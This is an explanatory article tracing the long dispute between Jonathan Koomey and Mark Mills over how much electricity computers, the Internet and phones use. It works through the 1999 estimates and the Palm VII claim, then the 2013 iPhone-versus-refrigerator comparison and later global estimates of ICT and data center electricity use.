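# Jonathan Koomey's Dispute with Mark Mills over "The Cloud Begins with Coal" (2013)

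## The earlier dispute: Mills's 1999 and 2000 claims about the Internet's electricity

Jonathan Koomey and Mark Mills have disagreed since 1999 about how much electricity computers and the Internet use. Their best-known clash came in August 2013, when Mills (2013) wrote in *The Cloud Begins With Coal* that delivering an hour of video a week to a phone or tablet uses more network electricity in a year than two new refrigerators use. Time's *The Surprisingly Large Energy Footprint of the Digital Economy* (2013) shortened this to the claim that an iPhone probably uses more electricity than a refrigerator. Koomey recalled in *The electricity used by iPhones and refrigerators, take two* that Mills had made nearly the same claim in 2000 about a handheld computer called the Palm VII.

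During the earlier dispute, Mills ran a consultancy and was science advisor to the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the coal-centered Western Fuels Association. Koomey was a staff scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where he had led a 1995 study of the electricity that office equipment uses. He later moved to Stanford. By 2013, Mills headed the Digital Power Group, a technology and investment advisory firm. Two coal-industry groups sponsored "The Cloud Begins with Coal."

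### Units and accounting

A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the electricity that a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh. Around 2000, a typical American refrigerator used about 900 kWh a year, and the United States used roughly 3,300 TWh a year.

A handheld device uses almost no electricity itself. The base stations, telephone exchanges, routers and servers that support it use much more, and they run in order to serve such devices. Counting this equipment, which Mills called "behind the wall", is therefore legitimate in principle, and Koomey has done it too. Dividing its electricity use among users is difficult, since thousands of people may share one router. A common method is to divide a network's electricity use by the data it carries, which gives its electricity intensity in kilowatt-hours per gigabyte (kWh/GB), and then multiply that by the data each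 user moves. Analysts may also add embodied energy, the energy used to manufacture the equipment, spread over its years of use.

### The Forbes article

On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Mills and Peter Huber, a columnist at the magazine. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins 1999) reproduces the article in full. Huber and Mills estimated that the Internet used about a pound of coal for every 2 megabytes of data. A pound of coal yields roughly one kWh of electricity, so their estimate equals about 500 kWh/GB.

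They began their national estimate with a typical PC and its peripherals, which they wrote needed about 1,000 watts. They put the average user's time online at 12 hours a week and said this implied about 1,000 kWh a year, though the two figures imply about 620. At least 100 million devices were on the Internet, each using hundreds to thousands of kWh a year, for a total by their estimate of 290 TWh, or 8% of US electricity. Including computers and chips outside the network raised the share to 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade.

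The article drew on calculations in Mills's report *The Internet Begins with Coal*, which the Greening Earth Society published that same May. The report's forecast was more moderate, with the Internet using 30–50% of the nation's electricity supply within two decades. *Forbes* did not tell its readers about the report's sponsor. When challenged, Mills replied that the sponsor was identified on the report's cover.

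Amory Lovins, an energy-efficiency advocate and head of research at the Rocky Mountain Institute, wrote to Mills in June to challenge his numbers, which he could not reconstruct. Mills cited a survey by the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics office, which had found 43 million PCs in commercial buildings in 1995. He read the survey as showing that those PCs used 98 TWh of electricity, and he argued that the total must have at least doubled because the number of PCs had since grown about fivefold. Lovins divided the 98 TWh by the 43 million PCs and got 2,279 kWh per PC, which would require each machine to draw 260 watts day and night. He then went back to the survey and found that the 98 TWh covered all office equipment, including mainframes, printers, copiers and cash registers.

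Joseph Romm, a former Energy Department official, compared the growth in electricity use that Mills attributed to the Internet between 1996 and 1998 with the recorded growth in electricity sales to buildings. Mills's figure was larger. For it to be right, everything else in those buildings would have had to use less electricity, despite an economic boom and a record hot summer.

Mills kept asking his critics what the right total was if his was wrong. By August he was declining to discuss details until they produced a "bottom line" of their own. This reasoning fails, because a critic can show that an estimate rests on bad inputs without having a better estimate. But Mills's question did point to a real gap in knowledge. Lovins had answered "Nobody knows" when Mills asked him how much electricity the Internet's equipment used.

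### The Berkeley memo

Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues made the first full set of corrections for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (9 December 1999). They kept the categories in Mills's table and replaced the inputs they could check.

| Category | Mills, TWh a year | Berkeley memo, TWh a year | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large Internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 250 kW per machine cut to 19.2 kW |
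| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | 4 million machines cut to 0.8 million; 1.5 kW to 0.3 kW |
| Telephone central offices | 43 | 4.8 | Recalculated from minutes of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 1,000 watts cut to 200; fewer hours for typical users |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | As for office PCs |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 1 kW cut to 0.3 kW |
| Routers in local and private networks | 8 | 0.4 | 1 kW cut to 0.05 kW |
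| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 1,500 kWh per PC cut to 300 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The largest correction was to mainframes. Mills had assumed 125 kW for each machine and another 125 kW for cooling. Berkeley's own new supercomputer, among the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kW. IBM rated its S/390, which Mills had cited as an example of the latest mainframes, at no more than 6.4 kW, and equipment usually draws half its rating or less. Koomey's team therefore took 3.2 kW, multiplied it by four to allow for peripherals, and added 50% for cooling. The resulting figure of 19.2 kW per mainframe cut Mills's total by 66.5 TWh, or 22%.

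Mills had misread his source on web servers. It counted five million web sites, and he took 70% of them, rounded up to four million, and treated each one as a separate computer, even though a single server can host dozens of sites.

People argued longest about Mills's assumption that a PC used 1,000 watts. The Berkeley group had measured a recent Pentium III computer at about 40 watts, and a typical 17-inch monitor used about 90. Mills replied that his figure included equipment behind the wall. He also argued that 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week equals 200–300 watts for 50 hours, which was closer to how long people left their machines on. Koomey and colleagues examined their own building's network and found only tens of watts of shared equipment per computer beyond the routers, far less than the 800 or so needed to reach 1,000. Mills had also set out to measure Internet use, and most of the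 50 hours had nothing to do with the Internet.

For embodied energy, they used data from the Japanese manufacturer NEC, which put the emissions from making a desktop PC at the equivalent of 128 kg of carbon dioxide. If all of that came from Japanese electricity, at 0.42 kg per kWh, the PC would have taken about 300 kWh of electricity to make. They treated this as an upper bound, since some of the emissions came from burning fuel directly.

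The corrected total was about an eighth of Mills's. Some of the new inputs were also guesses. The team assumed five sites per server, used a round fourfold allowance for peripherals, and called the whole exercise preliminary. Even if all its figures were doubled, Mills's total would still be about four times as high.

### Testimony, rebuttal and a full count

Mills defended his estimate before a House subcommittee on 2 February 2000, at a hearing on the Internet and the Kyoto Protocol, the international climate treaty. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, Koomey (2000) reprinted the testimony with replies throughout. Mills called his method "sequential approximation". He told the subcommittee that one can roughly estimate the size of a stadium crowd from the hot dogs and soft drinks it buys. Koomey replied that this works only when the inputs are accurate.

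Mills asked how office PCs could now account for only 7 TWh when the Berkeley laboratory's own 1995 study had found that computers and related equipment in commercial buildings used about 50 TWh. Koomey answered that the 50 TWh included printers, mainframes and minicomputers. PCs and monitors used 17 TWh, and under Mills's own assumptions, that 45% of business PCs were online and spent about a third of the working week on the Internet, only 2.5 TWh of that was for Internet use. Mills also cited a survey by the firm Netcraft as hard data for his figure of four million servers, but Netcraft explained on its methodology page that it counted every domain name as a separate server, even where one computer hosted many.

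Mills's complaint that the laboratory would not name a figure has more merit. He had asked whether he could quote it as believing that the Internet used 1% of the nation's electricity, and Koomey had refused. Koomey thought the Internet's share was the wrong thing to ask about, since people also use the same PCs to write letters and keep accounts, and he did not want to derive an absolute number from an analysis he considered so shaky. The reasoning is sound, but the memo had already given a corrected total of 36 TWh, which is about 1% of US electricity.

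Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues (2001) produced a better total in *Electricity used by office equipment and network equipment in the U.S.* by trying to count all such equipment, rather than deciding what counts as Internet use. They sorted office equipment into 11 types and estimated the stock of each from shipments and lifetimes. They then combined the power each type drew when active, idling and off with the hours it spent in each state, allowing for the share of machines whose power-saving features worked. An office desktop used an estimated 213 kWh a year and its display 205 kWh.

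The total for the end of 1999, including network equipment, was 74 TWh, about 2% of US electricity. In his rebuttal, Koomey added 12 TWh for telephone exchanges and at most 21 TWh for manufacturing, which raised the share to about 3%. Mills's comparable figure was 13%, about four times too high. The factor of eight applies only to his narrower estimate for the Internet.

The journal *Energy* published a version of the study in 2002. The study was weakest on servers, minicomputers and mainframes, for which the team had few measurements, and on network equipment, which the team had to estimate from sales revenue.

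In January 2002, Kurt Roth, Fred Goldstein and Jonathan Kleinman of the consultancy Arthur D. Little published an independent study for the Department of Energy. In *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*, Koomey says it validated the Berkeley work. Roth's team estimated that routers, switches and hubs used about 6 TWh in 2000, twice what the Berkeley group had found for network equipment a year earlier, but Mills had estimated 24 TWh for routers alone.

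### The Palm VII and the refrigerator

In a speech in 2000, Mills held up a wireless Palm handheld and said it used as much electricity as a refrigerator, because of all the equipment it connected to. He and Huber repeated the comparison in the *Wall Street Journal* on 7 September. Koomey emailed Mills the same day asking where to find the calculation. Koomey (2001) lists nine requests over nine months, and in the last he complained that no documentation had ever arrived. Mills had meanwhile written in the *American Spectator* that each user's share of the network's electricity use was 1,000 to 2,000 kWh a year.

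Koomey, Chong and colleagues (2003) had no method to check, so they devised one in *Network electricity use associated with wireless personal digital assistants*, which the *Journal of Infrastructure Systems* published in September 2004. They used average allocation, which assigns each user a share of a network's total electricity in proportion to the data they use. Most of the electricity figures came from Roth's team, and Koomey's group doubled them to cover cooling and other auxiliary equipment.

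Dividing the cellular network's 4.8 TWh by its 18,000 terabytes of traffic in 2000 gave about 0.27 kWh per megabyte. The same calculation for the Internet, with 47 TWh and 348,000 terabytes, gave about 0.14 kWh per megabyte. The telephone system that linked the two added almost nothing.

These are high intensities, and Mills was right that moving data took a lot of electricity. But his comparison failed because a Palm VII moved so little data. It could handle only simple email and clippings from web pages, and according to the manufacturer the average active user transferred about 100 kilobytes a month, or 1.17 megabytes a year. The network electricity attributable to that data was 0.45 kWh a year. A refrigerator of the time used 2,000 times as much. (The factor in the paper is only "more than 1,000"; Koomey has since used the larger figure.) Even the heaviest 1% of users, at 1.5 megabytes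 a month, accounted for only 6.8 kWh each a year, less than a hundredth of a refrigerator's consumption. To reach the bottom of Mills's range at these intensities, a Palm VII would have had to move about 2.5 gigabytes a year.

Koomey and colleagues limited the result to the year 2000 because newer handhelds were already moving much more data over changing networks, and the researchers did not know whether traffic per device or total traffic was growing faster.

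### Mills's defense of his early work

In a note to the 2013 report, Mills writes that his was the first estimate of the Internet's aggregate electricity use and that it led the EPA and many other organizations to fund research. He says it also drew "remarkably vituperative" comments. These presumably include Lovins's remark to him that an undergraduate paper of the same quality would risk a failing grade.

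The critics' own writings support much of this. The Berkeley team acknowledged in their memo that their 1995 study had left out network hardware and that Mills's report showed a critical need for comprehensive data. The EPA later funded Koomey's rebuttal, the full count of office equipment and the Palm study. Koomey (2008) agrees that the controversy spurred the first major efforts to understand how much electricity servers use, though he calls the claims that started it dubious.

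The shortage of data is a weaker excuse than Mills suggests. Nobody had a reliable count of the country's routers, but researchers had been measuring the power use of PCs for years, and Lovins complained that the 1999 report cited none of their work. The shortage also does not explain why Mills was still telling Congress that a PC was a 1,000-watt device two months after the Berkeley memo had set out the measurements. Mills ends his note by saying that the accuracy of every such estimate, then and now, remains debatable. The studies of 1999 to 2002 differed by a factor of two on some kinds of equipment, but none produced an estimate near 13%.

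## What Mills's 2013 report argued, and how its totals have fared

The comparison with two refrigerators takes up one sentence and a footnote in "The Cloud Begins with Coal". In most of the report, Mills tries to estimate how much electricity the world's information and communications technology (ICT) uses. He counted data centers, networks, user devices and the factories that make this equipment. His total was about 1,500 TWh a year, which he described as approaching 10% of world electricity generation.

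The National Mining Association and the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity paid for part of the report, and Mills named both on the cover. He called it an "independent assessment" of the technical literature and wrote that his firm was responsible for its contents. The sponsors had an obvious interest in his conclusion that a growing digital economy needs cheap, reliable power and that coal is the world's largest source of it. But most of his starting figures came from other people's studies, including Greenpeace's.

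### The case for a higher total

Mills argued that earlier estimates of ICT's electricity use, which ranged from 1,100 to 1,800 TWh a year, relied on old data. Many estimates for networks went back to a 2007 analysis by Ericsson, a network equipment maker. The iPhone went on sale that year, and mobile traffic had since grown about 400-fold, almost all of it data rather than voice.

Carrying a gigabyte by radio also takes far more electricity than by fiber, and in emerging markets wireless was becoming the standard way to get online. David Douglas, a former chief sustainability officer at Sun Microsystems, credited Mills with this point in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Cloud Needs More Precise Energy Accounting*, writing that for most of the world the Internet means the mobile Internet.

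Mills then compared traffic growth with efficiency gains. Computing efficiency had improved more slowly since about 2005, and he quoted engineers who saw the same slowdown in networks. Forecasters expected mobile traffic to grow from 20 to more than 150 exabytes a year within five years (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). He wrote that networks would have to become nearly ten times as efficient to keep their electricity use from rising substantially.

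Mills did not expect efficiency to reduce total energy use, because it makes data cheaper and people then use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If use grows by a larger factor than efficiency does, total energy use rises. Mills gave the example of a 2012 processor that ran 30 times as fast as a 1995 one on ten times the power. It did three times as much work per unit of electricity, but running it all year took 400 pounds of coal instead of 40. Similarly, the cost of lighting fell 10,000-fold after 1800, and people used vastly more of it. Mills accepted that the effect fades once a market is saturated, as with American cars, which outnumber registered drivers, but he saw no sign of saturation in data.

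Mills quoted a warning by the network researcher Rod Tucker that networks' electricity use could approach the world's entire supply in 2025, but wrote that this would clearly not happen.

The argument has two weak points. Mills wrote that slowing efficiency gains and accelerating traffic "arithmetically" guarantee greater energy use. But energy use rises only if traffic grows faster than efficiency, and traffic can accelerate while still growing more slowly. Wireless data was also a small part of the total by some of his own figures. At the 2 kWh/GB he used in his phone comparison, 20 exabytes of mobile traffic would use 40 TWh, less than 3% of his 1,500 TWh total. At 15 kWh/GB, near the top of the range he gave, it would use 300 TWh.

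### How Mills built the total

For each part of the total, Mills began with published estimates and then added what he thought they had missed.

| Component | Published estimates, TWh a year | Mills's range, TWh a year | What Mills added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 250–350 | 250–350 | Nothing |
| Networks | 250–400 | 250–600 | An extrapolation from China Mobile |
| User devices | 460–550 | 460–1,200 | A fifth of televisions, and half of an unexplained US category |
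| Manufacturing | 400–750 | 560–800 | A fifth of new televisions |
| Sum | 1,360–2,050 | 1,520–2,950 | |

China Mobile, a cellular operator, had reported a 50% improvement in energy efficiency over about six years. Its electricity use still reached 12 TWh by 2011, double the 6 TWh it would have reached on its trend from before mobile broadband. Mills applied this doubling to the whole world, raising 250–400 TWh to 500–800, then lowered the top to 600 to allow for slower adoption and greater efficiency elsewhere. One company in one fast-growing market is limited evidence for a worldwide doubling. The published range also covered wired networks, which had not gone through the change Mills was trying to capture.

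Mills's other bold step added even more, as much as 600 TWh. The US Energy Information Administration has an "other" category for electricity use in commercial buildings that it cannot place elsewhere, which came to 500 TWh. Analysts could assign 150 TWh of it to elevators, medical scanners, water pumping and similar uses, which left 350 TWh unexplained. Mills assigned half of this to ICT because the agency listed "telecommunication equipment" among the category's contents, then scaled the result up to the world.

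Mills had no measurements showing that ICT equipment used this electricity. Telecommunications equipment also belongs under networks, which he had already counted. He acknowledged in a note that there was probably some double counting with data centers. In 1999, he had similarly treated a survey figure for all office equipment as if it covered only PCs.

Mills's totals are also inconsistent. His four parts add up to 1,520–2,950 TWh, but his heading for the total gives 1,100–2,800 TWh. His headline figure of 1,500 TWh, which he called a mid-range estimate, is slightly below the sum of his lowest figures. The world used about 20,000 TWh of electricity in 2013, so 1,500 TWh was about 7.5% of the total. A 10% share would be about 2,000 TWh, close to the middle of the range in his heading.

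### What belongs in the total

In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Bottom Line on iPhones vs. Refrigerators*, his reply to critics, Mills noted that other recent studies had put global ICT electricity use at roughly 1,000 TWh. He said his estimate differed because he used newer data and included wireless broadband and Internet-connected devices such as digital televisions.

Televisions matter because there are so many of them. Mills cited estimates of 400 to 700 TWh a year for the world's sets, as much as all other user devices together. He assigned a fifth of this to the Internet, a fraction he chose himself. Manufacturing adds even more, making up over a third of the low end of his total, but many studies of ICT's electricity use leave it out. Comparing 1,500 TWh with a figure that excludes manufacturing therefore overstates Mills's error.

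Mills's 10% figure could also be misread because it was a share of electricity, not of all energy. Douglas recalled that around 2007 people generally agreed that ICT used about 2% of the world's energy, so 10% sounded like a fivefold increase. He put electricity at around 40% of energy use, which makes 10% of electricity about 4% of energy. On that basis ICT's share had doubled in six years, roughly the pace Douglas had expected. He was more critical of Mills's method, saying that Mills mixed data from several years without adjusting for how quickly equipment and traffic were changing.

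### Later estimates

Malmodin and Lundén (2018), in *The energy and carbon footprint of the global ICT and E&M sectors*, give the best figures for a like-for-like comparison. They gathered data from about 100 large manufacturers, network operators and service companies. They estimated that ICT used 800 TWh of electricity in operation in 2010 and 805 TWh in 2015. They counted televisions and other entertainment equipment separately, and estimated that making the hardware in both groups took about 350 TWh a year.

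Adding the manufacturing and a fifth of the 355 TWh for televisions and set-top boxes brings their count close to Mills's boundary.

| Component | Mills, 2013, TWh a year | Malmodin and Lundén, for 2015, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 250–350 | 245, including company networks |
| Networks | 250–600 | 220 |
| User devices, with a fifth of televisions | 460–1,200 | 410 |
| Manufacturing | 560–800 | 350 |
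| Total | 1,520–2,950; headline 1,500 | 1,225 |

Every component is below the bottom of Mills's range, but his headline total is only about a fifth too high, a much smaller error than in 1999. Counting all televisions, games consoles, printers and other entertainment equipment raises the 2015 total to about 1,740 TWh, above his headline total. None of these figures supports the upper half of his range.

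The later estimates also have limits. Malmodin works for Ericsson and Lundén for the network operator Telia, so their employers also have a stake in the answer, and many operators gave them data only on condition of anonymity. Manufacturing is their least certain category. For data centers they relied heavily on studies by Koomey and others, so that part of the comparison is not independent of the dispute. Koomey had estimated 203–272 TWh for data centers in 2010, which overlaps with Mills's range, so the two men were never far apart on that component.

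Malmodin and Lundén's data on networks are the most relevant to the China Mobile step. Network operators used 185 TWh in 2010 and 242 TWh in 2015, a rise of about 30%, while the world's data traffic nearly quadrupled. Malmodin and Lundén concluded that ICT's electricity use follows the number of subscriptions rather than the volume of data. An operator needs equipment to cover an area and connect its customers even if they send very little data. Multiplying future traffic by today's kWh/GB, as Mills did when reasoning about growth, therefore exaggerates future demand.

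He also misjudged what smartphones would replace. He expected televisions to dominate the growth in user devices for years as they moved onto the Internet and screens grew to the size of walls. According to Malmodin and Lundén, the electricity used by entertainment equipment fell from 840 TWh in 2010 to 585 TWh in 2015, as screens became more efficient and people shifted time from televisions and PCs to phones. Charging the world's 3.7 billion smartphones took about 11 TWh in 2015, a tenth of what desktop PCs used.

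### The forecasts

Mills reproduced a Microsoft chart and wrote that, if it was roughly right, the world's data centers would approach 1,000 TWh within a decade. Koomey, Eric Masanet and three colleagues later studied most of that decade in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) and criticized forecasters for extrapolating from demand for computing while overlooking gains in efficiency. Koomey (2020) reported in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* that data centers used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%, while the number of computing tasks they hosted grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

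Mills was right that chips were improving more slowly, but operators saved energy elsewhere. They ran many virtual machines on each physical server, so the average number of servers per task fell by a factor of five. They also used less energy on cooling and other overheads. Mills had written in a caption that data centers would need to become 300% more efficient in five years just to hold their energy use steady. Koomey and his colleagues found that energy per task fell by about 20% a year, which is a threefold improvement in five years.

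Other researchers doubt that data centers' energy use was so flat. *How much energy do data centers use?* gives estimates for 2020 that range from 196 TWh, by Masanet's group, to 400 TWh, by Ralph Hintemann, both well below 1,000 TWh. Its author helped review 258 estimates published between 2007 and 2021 and considered only these two groups' global models credible.

Mills wrote that the electricity use of ICT as a whole would "only" double in a decade if efficiency improved enormously, and his chart showed that doubling. *ICT Sector Electricity Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Malmodin, Lövehagen and colleagues, 2023) used data from 150 companies and estimated that ICT used about 4% of world electricity in 2020. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, gives 920 TWh for that year, which was 15% more than in 2010. World electricity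 use grew by 28% over the same period, so ICT's share fell during a decade in which Mills had expected it to grow faster than before.

Mills was more accurate about where the growth would come from. He was right that wireless would push up electricity use, but he greatly overestimated by how much. Ericsson's *Decrease in ICT’s carbon footprint slows down* attributes 88 TWh of the increase between 2010 and 2020 to networks and only 25 TWh to data centers. Ericsson's *ICT used about 4% of the global electricity in the use stage* (2025) attributes to mobile networks 161 of the 247 TWh that network operators used in 2020.

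The pattern reversed after 2020. Ericsson estimates that ICT used nearly 1,100 TWh in 2024, up from 940 TWh in 2020. Data centers added about 90 TWh, largely because of artificial intelligence (AI), and networks added 23 TWh. The total was still far less than double its 2010 level. The sector's greenhouse gas emissions fell slightly over the same four years as companies bought more renewable power and grids became cleaner, so the link to coal in Mills's title had weakened.

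### Data center growth since 2020

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports faster growth and a higher total. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and that those built for AI used 50% more. It expects data centers to use about 950 TWh in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's November scenario, based on governments' stated policies, put that year's use at roughly 1,000 TWh. In 2025, two years after Mills's decade ended, data centers used about half the amount on his Microsoft chart, and they may reach the full amount about seven years late.

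AI supports part of Mills's rebound argument. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet total use is soaring. More people use AI, and they use it for video generation, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Greater efficiency is only one cause of this growth, alongside better models and enormous investment. Mills had mentioned a doctor consulting "artificial intelligence in the Cloud" as an example of new demand. But he placed most of ICT's electricity use outside data centers and thought the surge was already under way in 2013. If Koomey and his colleagues are right, data centers' electricity use stayed nearly flat for several more years.

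Recent growth has also called Koomey's expectations into question. In 2020 he wrote that known efficiency measures could hold data centers' electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of computing demand if industry and policymakers kept up their efforts. The IEA's figure for 2025 is more than twice his figure for 2018, although the two may have been calculated differently. The growth does not strictly refute his statement, which was conditional and covered only one doubling, but readers who took it as a forecast of flat demand were badly misled. In a UC Santa Barbara news release, Koomey had also warned against extrapolating rapid early growth too far, and Masanet said that projections for information technology fail beyond a few years. The recent growth does not support Mills's phone comparison, which depended on how much electricity mobile networks used in 2013.

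## Phone against refrigerator: the competing calculations

Mills set out his phone comparison in a footnote. He assumed an hour of high-definition video a week at 2.8 GB an hour, or about 146 GB a year. At 2 kWh/GB, a mobile network would use 291 kWh to deliver it, which he rounded to 300. He added 300 kWh for manufacturing the network's equipment and 100 kWh for manufacturing a tablet. The total is 700 kWh a year, as much as two refrigerators use at 350 kWh each. He left out data centers and the electricity for charging the device.

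Mills's footnote does not quite support the sentence it is attached to. In that sentence he wrote that the electricity goes to "the remote networks", but without the tablet the footnote's total is 600 kWh, less than his figure for two refrigerators.

Max Luke, a policy associate at the Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank, used different figures. The institute's *Bracing for the Cloud* put an iPhone's data use at 1.58 GB a month, or 19 GB a year. Luke multiplied this by 19 kWh/GB, a figure from the consultancy A.T. Kearney, and got 361 kWh a year, compared with 322 kWh for an efficient refrigerator. Adding 23.4 kWh for the phone's network connection and 3.5 kWh for charging raised its total to 388 kWh. Luke told Time that Mills had confirmed the calculation, although Mills's own calculation used nearly eight times as much data and about a tenth of the electricity per gigabyte.

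In *Does Your iPhone Use As Much Electricity As A Fridge?*, Koomey kept Mills's three components but replaced the inputs. He used 12 GB of data a year at 0.6 kWh/GB, or 7.2 kWh for running the network. He added half that amount, 3.6 kWh, for manufacturing the network and 50 kWh for manufacturing the phone, for a total of about 61 kWh.

David Douglas, a former Sun Microsystems executive, thought Mills had the better figure for intensity and Luke the better one for data. Writing for the Breakthrough Institute, he combined those two figures and got 178 kWh for Mills's version of the calculation and 65 kWh for Luke's.

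| Calculation | Data, GB a year | Intensity, kWh/GB | Running the network, kWh | Making the network, kWh | Making the device, kWh | Other, kWh | Total, kWh a year | Refrigerator used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills, August 2013 | 146 | 2 | 300 | 300 | 100 | – | 700 | Two at 350 |
| Breakthrough Institute | 19 | 19 | 361 | – | – | 27 | 388 | One at 322 |
| Koomey | 12 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 50 | – | 61 | Two at 550 |
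| Douglas, revising Mills | 19 | 2 | 39 | 39 | 100 | – | 178 | One at 350 |
| Douglas, revising Breakthrough | 19 | 2 | 38 | – | – | 27 | 65 | One at 350 |
| Mills, September 2013 | 146 | 2 | 300 | – | 100 | 15 | 415 | One efficient model |

### How much data a phone uses

Mills's rate of 2.8 GB an hour was the peak for Netflix's best picture quality. Koomey checked the data calculators that American carriers offered their customers and found rates about a tenth as high. Verizon's calculator gave 0.25–0.35 GB for an hour of video on a smartphone, and AT&T's gave 0.31 GB for an hour of high-definition video on a tablet. At those rates, the hour of video a week in Mills's calculation comes to 13–18 GB a year.

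Koomey's own figure of 12 GB a year comes from a survey by the market research firm NPD, in which smartphone users averaged about 1 GB of mobile data a month for all purposes. He therefore replaced someone who watches video weekly with an average smartphone user. The substitution makes little difference if the video streams at the carriers' rates, but a great deal if it streams at Netflix's best quality.

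Luke's figure of 1.58 GB a month came from the same survey. The trade publication Fierce Wireless, in *NPD*, listed the September 2012 averages for iPhone users as 1.58 GB at Verizon, 1.35 at AT&T, 0.72 at Sprint and 0.19 at T-Mobile. The iPhone Luke called average was therefore average for Verizon, the carrier whose iPhone users used the most data. Time later calculated that at T-Mobile's average and Mills's 2 kWh/GB, the network would use only 4.6 kWh a year for each iPhone. The carrier averages also exclude Wi-Fi, over which smartphone owners typically moved two to three times as much data, so much of the video people watched on phones never crossed a mobile network.

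Douglas also checked Mills's assumption of 12 GB a month against Mills's own numbers. Dividing 20 exabytes of annual mobile traffic by 1.2 billion subscribers gives about 1.4 GB a month each.

### Electricity per gigabyte

Koomey's main objection was that the figures for data use and electricity per gigabyte must come from the same generation of network. Swedish measurements for 2010 gave 37 kWh/GB for 2G and 2.9 for 3G, and an Australian model gave 0.4–0.8 for 4G. Base stations draw much of their power whether or not anyone is using them, so an old network that carries little data uses more electricity per gigabyte. People with 2G phones also download little because the connection is slow. Multiplying the 2G figure by a 4G user's data therefore gives a result that doesn't match any real phone's use.

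Luke's calculation has this fault. Koomey traced A.T. Kearney's 19 kWh/GB to a GSMA survey of 34 networks, though he could not find the number there. Sixteen of the networks were in developed economies and 18 in emerging ones. If the first group had all used 3G and the second 2G, their average would have been about 21 kWh/GB, so the 19 kWh/GB figure probably describes a mixture of 2G and 3G networks. Douglas also rejected the figure, because A.T. Kearney gave no source for it and he found no other figure above 5 kWh/GB in the references he checked.

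Mills's figure of 2 kWh/GB is harder to dismiss, but he wrongly attributed it to *The Power of Wireless Cloud*, a 2013 study by the Centre for Energy-Efficient Telecommunications (CEET) in Melbourne. Kerry Hinton, whom Koomey describes as the study's principal author, told Koomey he could not see how anyone had got 2 kWh/GB from it. In the study, a 4G link uses 328–615 microjoules per bit with 2010 technology, or 0.73–1.37 kWh/GB. At the study's assumed 26% annual improvement, this falls to 0.40–0.75 kWh/GB by 2012, which matches the range Hinton gave Koomey. These are modeled values for new equipment, and real networks also contain older equipment.

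Elsewhere in his report, Mills wrote that a wireless network uses the energy in a pound of coal, or roughly 1 kWh of electricity, to move a gigabyte, which is half the figure in his footnote. He also wrote that 4G uses 60 times as much energy as 2G to cover the same area, while Koomey calculated that it is about 60 times as efficient per gigabyte. Both can be true, because a 4G network that carries vastly more data can use more electricity in total but less per gigabyte.

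### Manufacturing and the refrigerator

Mills and Koomey apparently used the same engineering paper to estimate the energy needed to make a base station. Mills took manufacturing to use as much energy as five years of operation and assumed that operators keep the equipment for five years, so he doubled the operating figure. Koomey read from a chart in the paper that manufacturing takes about half as much energy as a base station uses over its lifetime. The two readings agree if the equipment lasts ten years. Mills also reported that manufacturing made up 25% of a cellular network's life-cycle energy in 2005 and 43% in 2007. By those shares, manufacturing took between a third and three-quarters as much energy as operation, which is closer to Koomey's ratio.

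For the device, Mills used 100 kWh a year and referred readers to "details in this report", but Koomey could find no source for the number. Koomey halved it because Apple's environmental data showed that making an iPhone caused about half the emissions of making an iPad. He said the result was almost certainly still too high, since much of the emissions from making a device come from chemicals rather than energy use.

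Mills wrote in his own report that manufacturing accounts for 70–90% of a smartphone's energy use when charging is the only other use counted. With Luke's figure of 3.5 kWh a year for charging, manufacturing would take about 8–32 kWh a year, which would reduce Koomey's total to between 19 and 42 kWh.

The calculations also use different refrigerators. Mills's 350 kWh was for a model with the government's Energy Star label, which goes to appliances that are more efficient than most. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told Koomey that the average new American refrigerator used 574 kWh in 2011. Compared with that average, Mills's 700 kWh equals 1.2 new refrigerators, and Luke's 388 kWh is about two-thirds of one.

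### Mills's reply

In his September 2013 reply for the Breakthrough Institute, Mills wrote that a phone or tablet can easily account for at least 400 kWh of electricity use a year. He kept 300 kWh for running the network and 100 for making the device, and added 15 for data centers, at 0.1 kWh/GB. The total was 415 kWh, about as much as one efficient refrigerator uses. He had dropped the 300 kWh for manufacturing the network "for the sake of simplicity", which reduced his original comparison from two refrigerators to one. He still maintained that a device's electricity use could approach that of two refrigerators if its owner used it heavily or lived where the network was older.

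Mills conceded that 146 GB a year was more than the average person used, but argued that "today's heavy user becomes tomorrow's average user." He expected data use per device to grow far faster than efficiency. This is a forecast, but his original sentence was in the present tense. A forecast would also have to use the future energy intensity of networks as well as future data use.

Mills was more persuasive about energy use per gigabyte. Published estimates ranged from 0.1 to 19 kWh/GB, and he now cited better sources for a figure of 2. A 2012 paper by Ericsson, Telecom Italia and Alcatel-Lucent gave 1–2 kWh/GB. An older analysis had put the figure at 38 in 2004, and an improvement of 26% a year would have reduced it to 2.5 by 2013. He noted that the lowest estimates assumed the most efficient equipment and that part of the traffic moved to Wi-Fi. 2 kWh/GB was a reasonable average for the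 mixed networks of 2013.

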